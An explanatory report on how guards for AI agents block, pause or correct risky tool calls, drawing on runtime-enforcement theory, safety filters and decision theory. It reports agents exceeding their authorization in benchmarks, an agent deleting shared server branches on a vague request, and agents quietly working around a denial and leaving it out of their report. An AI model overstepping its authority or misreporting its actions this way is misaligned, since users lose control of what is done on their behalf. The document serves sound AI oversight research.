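# Blocking, pausing or correcting an AI agent's risky action: what the evidence shows

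## The three responses to a risky action

An AI agent is a language model with access to software that lets it take actions such as sending email, running commands on a computer, spending money and changing files. A person gives it a task in ordinary words, and the agent works through the task in many small steps, most of which nobody watches. Developers therefore often add a guardrail, or guard, which is software outside the agent that inspects proposed actions before they run. When the guard finds a risk, it can block the action, pause and ask a person, or correct the action so that something else runs in its place.

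### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works. The software combines the user's request with standing instructions into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as running a specific command. If the model returns a tool call, the software runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a final message.

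The model only outputs text, which other software carries out. A guard checks the proposed action before that software runs it. In *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), the agent proposes an action $a_t$ at step $t$. The guard receives the user's task, a stored item about the user, the type of application, the record of earlier steps and $a_t$, and it returns one of three verdicts: execute, ask or refuse. The agent continues only after the verdict. Correction needs a fourth verdict, under which a different action $a'_t$ runs in place of $a_t$.

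A case from Anthropic's log of agent misbehavior, described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, illustrates the difference. A user asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code project, and it often exists both on the developer's own machine and on a server the team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The deletion was destructive, and the request was vague enough that the user may have meant only the local copies.

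### Blocking

A block stops the action without asking a person. In the example, nothing is deleted from the server. What the agent does next varies.

The harshest variant ends the run. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for the company's agent-building toolkit, describes how a check on a tool can throw an error that halts execution immediately. The branches survive, but the rest of the user's task is left unfinished.

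After a bare denial, the run continues and the agent learns only that the action did not run. It cannot tell whether the action was forbidden or the tool is broken, and it may well try the same thing in another form. A denial with reasons also gives the agent an explanation it can act on. For example, the OpenAI toolkit lets a check skip a tool call and return a message such as "Remove secrets before calling this tool."

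The agent can act on such a message, so designers have to decide how many times it may try again. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the guard returns a brief explanation and the agent proposes a revised action from the same state. The run counts as a failure if no proposal passes within a fixed limit. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), once the retries run out, the guard blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, with the full history attached. Claude Code also turns to the user after repeated denials. A system designed to avoid asking people may therefore still need to involve someone when retries fail.

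### Pausing

A pause holds the action until a human reviewer, usually the user, approves or rejects it. In the branch example, the user would see which branches the agent wants to delete and could reply that the ones on the server should stay.

A pause commonly takes the form of an approval request. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a process in which the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool, and the software returns the pending request with a saved state. The application collects the approval or rejection, and the same run resumes where it stopped. A developer can store that state and resume the run much later, so a pause need not tie up a computer, although the user's task does wait.

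A timed veto reverses the default, so the action runs unless someone objects. The guard announces the action and waits for a set period before letting it run. The reviewer doesn't have to respond, but silence counts as consent even when the reviewer is away. OpenAI advises the opposite for cybersecurity agents: if the review times out, the system should fail closed, meaning that the action does not run.

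The reviewer can also take over the work entirely. Google describes this option for the agent in its Chrome browser. A separate checker vetoes actions that do not serve the user's stated goal and sends feedback to the planning model, which can hand control back to the user after repeated failures.

### Correcting

A correction lets the run continue with a different action. The mildest kind edits the arguments of a tool call. Strands Agents' *Interventions*, the documentation of another framework for building agents, gives the example of a guard that strips US social security numbers from an outgoing email. A guard can also substitute one action for another, such as moving files to a trash folder instead of erasing them. Or it can insert a step, such as a backup, before running the action as proposed.

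Suppose the guard rewrites the branch command so that it deletes only the copies on the user's machine. The branches on the shared server survive and the agent finishes its run. But the developer who wrote the rewriting rule, or a model that applied it, has now interpreted "clean up" for the user. If the user did mean the server, the old branches are still there. Deleting only the local copies may not even be the safer interpretation, because a local branch can hold work that its owner never uploaded.

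An easily overlooked design choice determines whether the user learns that an action was corrected. Anthropic lets users and companies attach hooks to Claude Code. These are small programs that run at fixed points in the agent's loop, and they can rewrite a tool call before it runs. If a hook returns the rewritten call with the decision "allow", the call normally runs without a prompt, and the hook's stated reason goes only to a debug log. This is a silent correction despite the log entry, because disclosure requires that the user learn of the change at the time, in a form they would notice. If the hook returns "ask" instead, the correction is disclosed, because the user sees the changed call and decides whether to run it.

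The agent may not find out about the edit either. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) defines a "modify" response that returns the edited action to the agent as if it were the original, so the agent bases all its later reasoning on the edited version. This keeps the run coherent but gives the agent no reason to mention the edit in its closing report. The architecture keeps a tamper-evident record of every decision, which helps an auditor afterwards but does little for the user at the time.

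Edits can also cause conflicts between guards. Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic warns that in this mode Claude Code can deny a call that a hook has edited, because the hook changed the call after the model reviewed it. The agent can then issue the edited call itself, so that the model reviews the new version.

The agent can also make the correction itself after the guard blocks an action. Suppose the guard denies the deletion on the server and gives its reasons, and the agent then deletes the local copies instead and reports that the cleanup is finished. The guard's log shows a block, but the user got a correction, and may not know it if the report leaves out the denial. Some designs invite this second attempt. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes a system that returns the guard's objection to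 the agent, which can refuse or revise, and the guard checks any revised call. Anthropic instructs its agent to look for a safer path after a denial without working around the block. A second check can catch another harmful call, but it cannot determine which branches the user meant. It therefore makes more sense to classify a response by what finally ran and who chose it than by the guard's verdict.

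### What products call them

Products group these responses differently. Strands has five typed decisions, two of which block the action. "Deny" cancels the action and skips any guards that haven't run yet. "Guide" also cancels it, but lets every guard add feedback and then has the model try again. OpenAI separates automatic checks, which it calls guardrails, from human review, which covers pauses.

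| Response | Strands | OpenAI's toolkit | Claude Code hooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the action run | proceed | allow | allow |
| Block | deny, guide | reject with a message, or halt the run | deny |
| Pause | confirm | approval request | ask, defer |
| Correct | transform | no verdict that edits a tool's arguments | rewritten input, with allow or ask |

The gap in OpenAI's column means that a correction there will usually come by way of a denial that the agent acts on.

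A response labeled a pause may not involve a person. In Strands, a developer can supply the answer to a "confirm" in advance, so the agent never stops. OpenAI likewise lets "a person or policy" approve a sensitive action. When a policy decides, no person sees the action, and the supposed pause is an automatic rule.

When several guards return different decisions about one action, the framework needs a ranking. Strands Agents puts deny first, then confirm, guide, transform and proceed, so one guard's decision to ask the user takes priority over another's decision to edit the action. Claude Code's hooks also put deny first, then ask and allow.

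### What is at stake

The choice of response affects how much harm the guard prevents, whether the task gets done, how much human attention is needed, and how much say the user keeps in what happens. In the branch example, blocking and correcting both protect the server without taking any of the user's time, but only pausing lets the user clarify what the request meant.

Guards also make mistakes. A miss is a harmful action that the guard lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless action that it stops or sends to a reviewer. As rates:

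$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{harmful actions let through}}{\text{all harmful actions}}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{harmless actions stopped or sent to a reviewer}}{\text{all harmless actions}}$$

The harm a false alarm does depends on the response. If the guard ends the run, the user loses the whole task. If it denies the action and gives reasons, the agent may only have to retry once, and if it asks for approval, the reviewer spends a moment reading the request. A silent correction changes something the user legitimately wanted without alerting them. Pausing also adds a second point where a harmful action can get through, because the reviewer can approve it. This becomes more likely as requests pile up and the reviewer's attention drops (alert fatigue).

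How much a miss matters depends on how far someone can undo the action afterwards. Tallam sorts actions into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable, and requires explicit authorisation for non-compensable actions. Nobody can unsend an email. A deleted branch falls in between, because a colleague who still has a copy can upload it again, but if no copy exists the work may be gone.

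The user's say is harder to measure than the other three and is easily confused with harm prevention. An agent overreaches when it goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised, even if nobody is hurt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes action overreach, such as phoning the airport when the task did not call for it, from data overreach, such as reading the user's bank activity to help plan a travel budget. A guard that checks only for damage would probably allow the phone call.

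### How often agents overstep

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (October 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill measured overreach by AI agents. They expanded 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions into 286 tasks. For each task they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as finishing, and which actions would be out of bounds. They ran every task with four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, at two levels of reasoning effort and inside three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. There was no guard to block out-of-bounds actions, and each task could be finished without them.

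Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and program to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning effort made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs where they completed the task, about the same as the overall rate.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the result as an overstep in one of every five tasks a user delegates, which is too strong. They built the tasks around situations known to lead agents to overstep, such as an instruction with a vague scope (like the branch request) or malicious text planted in a file. Ordinary work presumably contains fewer of these. However, the count could also be too low, because an AI judge checked only for the oversteps listed in advance for each task. The judge seems reliable, since it agreed with a human annotator on 97 of 100 runs.

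Two comparisons suggest that a guard should look for more than direct harm and hostile text. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped about as often when doing so caused direct harm (17.9%) as when it did not (20.8%), and the difference was not statistically significant. Across the whole benchmark, 36.6% of oversteps came from tasks where no direct harm followed, and a guard built to detect harm would have no basis for flagging those. In a second set of pairs, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than under malicious instructions (17.6%).

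Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The association held after the researchers adjusted for model, agent program, effort and type of task (odds ratio 0.60, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.75). Asking may not have caused the difference, because the agents chose when to ask and may have asked in runs where they were already being careful. The "user" was another language model, which replied whenever an agent wrote to it, kept the same intention throughout and refused every out-of-bounds proposal. Real users are slower and less consistent, and they get tired of being asked.

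## Formal theory: what a monitor can guarantee by stopping or by editing

Zhang and colleagues tested agents without a guard, so their results don't show whether a guard could have ruled out the oversteps with certainty. Computer security researchers studied a version of this question long before language-model agents existed. In their field, runtime enforcement, a monitor is software that watches another program's actions one at a time and intervenes before the program breaks a rule, which they call a policy. A guard is a monitor for an AI agent, so proofs about monitors apply to guards wherever the definitions fit.

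### Monitors that can only halt

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studies monitors that see only the steps a program has taken so far and can respond only by terminating it. He describes each policy with a security automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them as actions arrive. If no rule covers the next action, the monitor halts the program before that action runs.

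One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a state called "no file read", where the program may do anything. When the program reads a file, the automaton moves to "file read", which has no rule for sending. If the program then tries to send a message, the automaton stops it just before the message goes out. A program that sends before it reads can finish. Rules about order matter for AI agents because an instruction planted in an email can steer an agent into a harmful series of calls that each look ordinary, as *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out. Agent-C, a system described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), checks such rules while the model is still generating the tool call.

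Schneider proved that halting can enforce only policies of the form "nothing bad ever happens", known as safety properties. A monitor can't see the future, so when it halts a program it rejects the actions so far, whatever might have followed. It also has to act at some definite step. Every forbidden run must therefore begin with a finite stretch that no continuation could redeem. If $P$ is the set of allowed runs, $\sigma$ a run, $\sigma[..i]$ its first $i$ actions and $\tau$ any continuation, then

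$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin P$$

A policy that requires something good to happen fails this test. If a customer has paid a seller, a monitor can block everything the seller does except deliver the goods, but the seller can still do nothing. The situation is never beyond repair, because the goods might still come. Likewise, a monitor can keep an agent from mailing a client's file to a stranger, but it can't make the agent finish the client's report.

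Halting cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's counterexample is a policy that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The violation happens at a definite moment, but halting the program can't prevent it because time keeps passing. A rule that an agent must answer customers within an hour has the same problem.

Safety alone is also easy to guarantee. A monitor that enforces a stricter policy than necessary still enforces the necessary one. In the extreme case, it halts every program immediately, which is safe but prevents any useful work.

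Schneider also considered a monitor that, instead of halting the program, notifies it of the rejected step so that it can try another. This is close to denying an agent's action and giving the reason. He found that adding notification as an option does not change which policies the monitor can enforce, and that requiring it leaves fewer enforceable policies, because under some policies no acceptable next step exists. Explaining a denial to an agent may well save the user's task, but it doesn't let the guard enforce anything that halting could not.

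### Monitors that can edit

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) gives monitors more ways to respond. It treats a monitor as something that turns the sequence of actions a program attempts into the sequence that runs. A truncation automaton can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions and let the program continue, and an insertion automaton can add actions. An edit automaton can do all of this.

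Their running example is a market where customers take apples and pay for them. In a simple version of the policy, nobody may take an apple before paying. Suppose a customer tries to take an apple and then browse, without ever paying.

| Monitor | Response to "take, browse" | What runs |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | halts at "take" | nothing |
| Suppression | drops "take", allows the rest | browse |
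| Insertion | adds a payment before "take" | pay, take, browse |
| Edit | replaces "take" with a warning, allows the rest | warn, browse |

All four results obey the policy. The customer would hardly regard them as equivalent, though, since the insertion automaton has spent the customer's money.

Researchers judge such monitors by two requirements. Soundness means that whatever runs obeys the policy. Transparency means that if the attempted sequence already obeyed the policy, the monitor leaves it unchanged, or at least replaces it with something equivalent in effect. Writing $M(\sigma)$ for what runs when the program attempts $\sigma$, and $\approx$ for equivalence:

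$$\text{soundness: } M(\sigma) \in P \text{ for every } \sigma \qquad\qquad \text{transparency: } \sigma \in P \Rightarrow M(\sigma) \approx \sigma$$

Transparency excludes the monitor that halts everything. All four monitors in the table meet both requirements if they leave "pay, take" alone.

Editing becomes more powerful than halting when the policy lets the customer pay either before or after taking the apple. A truncation automaton cannot enforce this policy correctly, because the payment may never come if it allows the "take", and halting would break the valid sequence "take, pay". An edit automaton can hold the "take" until the customer pays, then release both actions together. If the customer browses instead of paying, the automaton discards the "take" and issues a warning.

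This works only if the program keeps running while the monitor holds back its action. A language-model agent usually waits for the result of each tool call before it chooses the next one. To hold back a purchase without stalling the agent, the monitor would have to make up a result, and the agent would then plan as if the purchase had gone through.

### What editing adds for AI agents

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies the theory to agents that use tools. The guard must allow, block or replace each action before it takes effect, and nobody can reverse the action afterwards. Suppose the policy is that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton can enforce this by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives. A guard that has to decide at once must let the payment through, because "pay, confirm" is a valid sequence and a transparent guard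 can't interfere with valid sequences. If the confirmation never comes, the policy is violated and the payment can't be reversed. Replacing the payment doesn't help either, because a different action would break the valid sequence and an equivalent action would still be a payment.

Such a guard can therefore enforce only safety properties, and in Ray's model, replacing actions gives no guarantee that blocking doesn't already give. Replacement can, however, make false alarms less harmful. Suppose the guard flags a fraction $\alpha$ of harmless actions, each block causes the user a loss of 1 unit, and each replacement causes a loss of at most $\ell$. Replacing instead of blocking then lowers the expected loss per harmless action from $\alpha$ to at most $\ell\alpha$. With a false-alarm rate of 10% and $\ell = 0.3$, the expected loss falls from 0.10 to at most 0.03.

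This saving depends on the assumptions that a safe replacement exists and that it is no worse for the user than a block. The second assumption is doubtful for agents, because a user may well prefer no email to one with the wrong content. In that case $\ell$ is greater than 1 and the correction does more damage than the block. Ray also treats a pause as a kind of replacement, but only for an idealized reviewer who always returns a safe action. The proofs do not cover a reviewer who can be wrong.

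The guard can also be wrong. Ray's example is an assistant that handles email and payments. A limit on daily transfers to any one recipient needs only a reliable counter and a clock, and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access needs only a record of the revocation. A ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients is harder to enforce, because it relies on a classifier to recognize personal information, which will sometimes fail. If the classifier has an independent 5% chance of missing each violation, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

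A block can also change what the agent tries next. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically without a guard. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation, so nobody could predict the guard's effect from unguarded runs alone. Ray also ran 389 tasks with and without a guard model. With one guard, planted attacks succeeded in 29 tasks only when the guard was absent, and in 22 only when it was present. With a stricter guard, these counts were 34 and 5, but that guard stopped 78% of the agent's calls in a larger test. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that runtime methods guarantee safety only for one step or a short horizon, and that blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that the task ends safely.

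### Choosing among valid corrections

Soundness and transparency leave open much of what a monitor does with invalid behavior. Bielova and Massacci (2008) came across this gap by accident in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?* As an exercise, they tried to prove that the apple-market automaton enforced its policy, using the theorem from the paper that contains the example. They failed, and found that the theorem's method builds a different automaton. The two automata handle valid behavior the same way, apart from the order of "take" and "pay", which the example treats as equivalent, but they can handle invalid behavior very differently.

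Suppose a customer takes one apple without paying, browses, then pays for two apples and takes two. The example automaton issues a warning and completes the sale of the two apples. The theorem's automaton outputs only the longest valid initial part of the customer's actions. Because the unpaid apple came first, it outputs nothing, and it will block every later purchase too. Yet both automata are sound and transparent.

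The two requirements do not specify how much a monitor should change an invalid sequence, a criticism that *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) credits to Bielova and colleagues. Fifteen years after Bielova and Massacci's report, Taleb, Hallé and Khoury (2023), in *A Modular Pipeline for Optimal Enforcement of Security Properties at Runtime*, still found no guidance in the literature on how to choose the best of several valid replacements. For an AI agent, this choice is most of what matters to the user. Every correction starts from an action that the guard classifies as invalid, and the theory offers the least guidance for those actions.

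### Shields

Work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, offers more specific rules for choosing a replacement. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two designs for a monitor called a shield. One gives the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses. The other replaces the learner's chosen action only if it is unsafe.

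In one example, the learner controls the inflow valve of a 100-liter water tank, which must neither overflow nor run dry. Each valve setting must last at least three seconds. Up to 2 liters flow in per second when the valve is open, and the outflow may be zero. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because from 94 liters, three seconds of inflow could add 6 liters and fill the tank to its limit. The shield can block the action before anything goes wrong because it has a model of how the water level can change.

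When the shield described by Alshiekh and colleagues overrides the learner, it substitutes a safe action that is, in the paper's words, "arbitrary but fixed". The paper promises "minimum interference", meaning that the shield intervenes only when it must, but it doesn't limit how much the replacement may differ from the learner's choice.

They also describe a variant in which the learner ranks several actions and the shield runs the first safe one. In one of their grid-world tests, a robot had to avoid walls and a moving opponent. The learner found the best path only when the shield chose from three ranked actions and the learner was not penalized for unsafe ones. In all their experiments, shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones.

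Shields have become easier to build. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that automatically generates the necessary model from a simulated grid world. An agent that handles email has no comparable simulator, because the consequences of a message depend on what its recipients do.

### Safety filters

Control engineers have a more exact rule for replacement. Their safety filters take the command that a controller requests and send the closest command that keeps the machine safe. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrated the method on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. In the form given in *Safety of Dynamical Systems with Multiple Non-Convex Unsafe Sets* (2021), the filter solves

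$$\min_u\ \lVert u - \hat u \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) + \gamma(h(x)) \ge 0$$

Here $\hat u$ is the requested command and $u$ is the command that the filter sends. The function $h(x)$ measures the safety margin in the current state $x$, and $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes. The constraint limits how fast the margin can shrink, and the limit is stricter when the margin is smaller.

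A cart $h$ meters from a wall drives toward it at $u$ meters per second, so $\dot h = -u$. With $\gamma(h) = h$, the constraint becomes $u \le h$, and the filter sends the smaller of the requested speed and $h$. *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) uses the same one-dimensional rule.

Suppose the controller requests 5 m/s when the cart is 3 meters from the wall. Stopping would be safe, at a squared distance of $(0-5)^2 = 25$ from the request. A speed of 2 m/s would also be safe, at a squared distance of 9. A speed of 4 m/s would be closer to the request but would break the constraint. The filter sends 3 m/s, the closest speed the constraint allows, at a squared distance of 4. If the controller keeps requesting 5 m/s, the cart slows as it approaches and never touches the wall. Its distance from the wall after $t$ seconds is $3e^{-t}$ meters, which is about 1.1 meters after one second and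 0.4 after two. If the cart had been 10 meters away, the filter would have sent the requested 5 m/s unchanged.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) calls such a filter "minimally invasive", which here means that it changes the command as little as possible. Some designs also have a counterpart to formal transparency. For example, the filter in *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) is guaranteed to leave the original command unchanged throughout a defined region of normal operation.

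Making the smallest change at each moment can still lead to a poor result because, as *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* notes, the rule is optimal at each point but not over time. In simulations for the 2021 study of non-convex unsafe sets, filters that steered around obstacles created unwanted stable resting points.

### Why "smallest change" does not carry over to emails and purchases

The filter can guarantee the smallest change only if the distance between actions can be measured. If a steering angle of 12 degrees is unsafe, 10 degrees is a sensible substitute because it is only 2 degrees away. Emails have no such scale, since "I can approve the refund" and "I can't approve the refund" differ by two characters but mean opposite things, while a complete rewording might change nothing that the sender cares about.

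Even when a guard can compare prices, the substitute purchase closest in price may not suit the user. Suppose a user with a $300 limit asks for a flight on Friday morning, and the agent picks one for $340. The guard could substitute a $295 flight on Friday night, a $290 flight on Saturday morning or a $180 flight on Friday morning from an airport two hours away. The $295 flight is closest in price, but it leaves too late for a user who has to be at a wedding on Friday afternoon.

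One defense of automatic correction is that many actions contain numbers for which distance makes sense. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions for Economics* (2023) applies the same kind of filter to economic systems, and a guard could reduce a transfer to the largest amount that a limit allows. But the reduced amount may not serve its purpose. Forty dollars toward a $70 donation is probably welcome, but $40 toward a $70 parking fine may leave the fine unpaid. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can cut a proposed spend of 70 units to the 40 left in a budget. It therefore requires each repair to pass a separate test of whether it preserves the user's intent. Someone has to write that test without help from the mathematics of the filter.

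Developers could also train a model to measure the distance between two actions by how readily users accept one in place of the other. This might work for routine choices, such as meeting times, but it would replace the guarantee with a prediction. That prediction would be least reliable for unusual requests, where a wrong substitution is also hardest to foresee.

Ranking seems more promising. The agent could propose several actions in order of preference, as in the variant that Alshiekh and colleagues describe, and the guard would run the first safe one. This needs no measure of distance, and the ranking can draw on the agent's reading of the user's request. However, an agent that misread the request will probably rank the alternatives badly too. A ranking from the user ("if it's over budget, take a later flight") would solve this, but only for the cases the user thought of.

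In control engineering, squared distance doesn't measure what a driver would accept either, and the engineer has to decide how to weigh a change in steering against a change in braking. But a filter on a vehicle recalculates its command continually, so a poor substitution lasts a moment and the next command can compensate for it. An email is sent only once, so a bad edit can't be corrected in the same way. A small change is therefore a much safer default when someone can quickly undo it.

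A guard can reasonably make the smallest change if the user has stated which quantity matters and in which direction it may move. If the user hasn't, whoever chose how to measure the size of a change has decided what the user gets.

### Formal transparency does not mean telling the user

In the formal sense, a monitor is transparent if it leaves valid behavior alone. This is almost the reverse of the ordinary sense, in which people can see how a system works. The formal requirement puts no condition on what happens after a violation, and it never requires anyone to report an edit.

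Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to five people, one of them outside the company, and company policy forbids sending reports to outsiders. The guard deletes the outsider's address and the email goes out. The guard is sound because the email that was sent obeys the policy, and transparency does not apply because the attempted action was invalid. It therefore meets both requirements, even though the user believes that all five people have the report. Alshiekh and colleagues even count it as an advantage that the learner does not need to know about the replacing shield.

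In many physical systems this does little harm, because the people in charge usually want the outcome the filter is designed to produce. They also often notice when it acts, as pilots do when automatic ground-collision avoidance pulls their aircraft up. The sender of an email gets no such physical cue when a filter removes a recipient.

A designer can add disclosure as another policy, and the apple-market automaton already has a "warn" action. But whether a guard can enforce the policy by blocking depends on its wording. A guard can easily enforce "No edited action runs until the guard has displayed a notice", which is a safety property. "The user eventually learns of every edit" is not one, because at any moment the notice might still be on its way, so no guard can enforce it by blocking.

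Even then, the monitor can guarantee only that the notice is displayed, not that the user reads it, because it observes only actions. A designer could address this by requiring the user to acknowledge the notice before the edited action runs, but that would turn the correction into a pause.

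## Decision theory: when asking is better than allowing, blocking or correcting

A pause takes up the user's time, and the user may still approve a harmful action. Whether pausing is worthwhile depends on how likely the action is to be unwanted, how much harm it could do and how carefully the user checks it. Decision theory combines these factors into an expected loss for each response, calculated by multiplying the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The best response has the lowest expected loss.

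### The basic model

In the earlier example of an agent about to delete old branches from a shared server, we can measure all losses in minutes of the user's time. The numbers are only illustrative.

- $p$ is the chance that the user doesn't want the action.
- $H$ is the harm if an unwanted action runs. Suppose that rebuilding the lost work takes 1,000 minutes, or about two working days.
- $L$ is the loss if the guard blocks a wanted action. Suppose that the user then needs 20 minutes to delete the branches by hand.
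- $q$ is the cost of interrupting the user, here 1 minute.
- $r$ is the chance that the reviewer stops an unwanted action.

The expected costs are

$$C_{\text{allow}} = pH \qquad C_{\text{block}} = (1-p)L \qquad C_{\text{ask}} = q + p(1-r)H$$

Asking always costs the interruption, and it costs the full harm whenever the reviewer approves an unwanted action. It is cheaper than allowing if $q + p(1-r)H < pH$, which simplifies to $p > q/(rH)$. It is cheaper than blocking if $q + p(1-r)H < (1-p)L$, and solving this for $p$ gives the upper limit. Asking is therefore the best of the three when

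$$\frac{q}{rH} \;<\; p \;<\; \frac{L-q}{L+(1-r)H}$$

With a reviewer who stops 90% of unwanted actions ($r = 0.9$), asking is the best response when $p$ is between about 0.1% and 15.8%. The guard should allow the action below that range and block it above. If $r$ is only 0.136, the share of paid testers who stopped a dangerous command in an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the range shrinks to between 0.7% and 2.1%. A guard that could not ask anyone would switch from allowing to blocking at $p = L/(L+H)$, or about 2.0%, so asking an inattentive reviewer is useful only when allowing and blocking are almost equally good.

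The range disappears when $r$ falls to $q/L + q/H$, which is 5.1% here. Nearly all of that comes from $q/L$, so interrupting someone is harder to justify when blocking loses little.

If the stakes were higher, with 100,000 minutes of work (about 40 working weeks) in the branches, asking the 90% reviewer would be best only when $p$ is between about 0.001% and 0.19%. At $p = 5\%$, asking would beat blocking only if the reviewer stopped more than 99.6% of unwanted actions. The model therefore gives only qualified support to rules like Tallam's, which require explicit authorisation for actions that nobody can undo. For such actions, blocking is better than asking unless the reviewer is extremely reliable or the action is very probably fine.

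### Where the model comes from

The idea of declining to decide is much older than AI agents. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can reject a case instead of classifying it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of $c$, the system should reject whenever the probability of the positive class lies between $c$ and $1-c$. With $c = 0.2$, it rejects when that probability is between 20% and 80%. The range for asking reduces to this rule when $q = c$, both kinds of error are equally bad ($H = L = 1$) and the reviewer never makes a mistake ($r = 1$). The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out that rejection is pointless if its loss is greater than that of always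 making a prediction.

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied similar reasoning to software that acts for a user. His example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. The expected utility of each possible response changes linearly with this probability, and the best response changes where the lines cross. This gives two thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower one, asked the user between the two, and opened the calendar above the higher one.

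The thresholds in Horvitz's model depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so the program should require a higher probability that the user wants the window before opening it. Users could influence how often the program interrupted them by entering their own utilities or setting the two thresholds directly. The stakes were low, though, because a user could close an unwanted window.

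Horvitz assigns a value to asking but doesn't model a reviewer who gives the wrong answer. Research on learning to defer does account for reviewer error. The system learns to hand a case to a person when the person is likely to do better on it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, showed that the reject option, which lets a model decline to predict, is the special case of learning to defer in which the person's expected loss is the same on every example. They imagine a model that is bad at recognising a rare form of skin cancer. If the doctor is even worse at it, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) provided a training method whose ideal solution chooses correctly between model and expert.

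So $r$ depends on the action. A user may notice at a glance that an email is going to the wrong client, yet approve a deletion command disguised in encoded text. Even if both actions have the same $p$ and $H$, a guard should ask about the email and block the command.

### Adding correction

Let $s$ be the chance that a correction matches what the user wants, and $M$ the cost of a wrong edit. If the edit removes all the harm of the original action, its expected cost is

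$$C_{\text{correct}} = (1-s)M$$

$M$ depends on whether the guard tells the user about an edit. Suppose a user who is told immediately can fix a wrong edit in 10 minutes. If the edit is silent, the user discovers the mistake later, perhaps after colleagues have relied on the result, and needs 60 minutes to fix it. With $p = 5\%$ and $s = 0.8$, the options compare as follows.

| Response | Calculation | Expected cost (minutes) |
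|---|---|---|
| Disclosed correction | 0.2 × 10 | 2 |
| Ask, $r = 0.9$ | 1 + 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000 | 6 |
| Silent correction | 0.2 × 60 | 12 |
| Block | 0.95 × 20 | 19 |
| Ask, $r = 0.136$ | 1 + 0.05 × 0.864 × 1,000 | 44.2 |
| Allow | 0.05 × 1,000 | 50 |

Disclosed correction has the lowest expected loss, and making the same edit silently has six times as much. To do better than asking an attentive reviewer, an edit has to be right more than 40% of the time if it is disclosed and more than 90% if it is silent. Silent correction still does better than blocking, and much better than asking a reviewer who barely looks.

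### What happens when the assumptions change

This ranking depends heavily on the assumption that the edit removes all the harm. Deleting only the local branches, for example, could still destroy work that was never uploaded. If a fraction $e$ of the expected harm remains, the expected loss from a correction rises by $epH$, or $50e$ minutes. Asking the attentive reviewer is then better than a disclosed correction once $e$ exceeds 8%, and blocking is better than a disclosed correction once $e$ exceeds 34%. For a silent correction, blocking is better once $e$ exceeds 14%. With 100,000 minutes at stake, blocking is better than even a disclosed correction if the edit leaves more than 0.34% of the harm. Severe harm is therefore a reason to block unless the edit is almost certain to prevent it.

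The value of $s$ is also questionable. At $p = 5\%$, 95% of users wanted the original action, so an edit can be right 80% of the time only if it also suits most of them. Moving files to a trash folder probably does, but deleting only the local branches doesn't suit anyone who wanted the server cleaned up. If that edit suited none of the 95%, $s$ could be at most 5%. The expected loss from the correction would then be at least 9.5 minutes if disclosed and 57 if silent, which would make the silent correction worse than letting the original action run.

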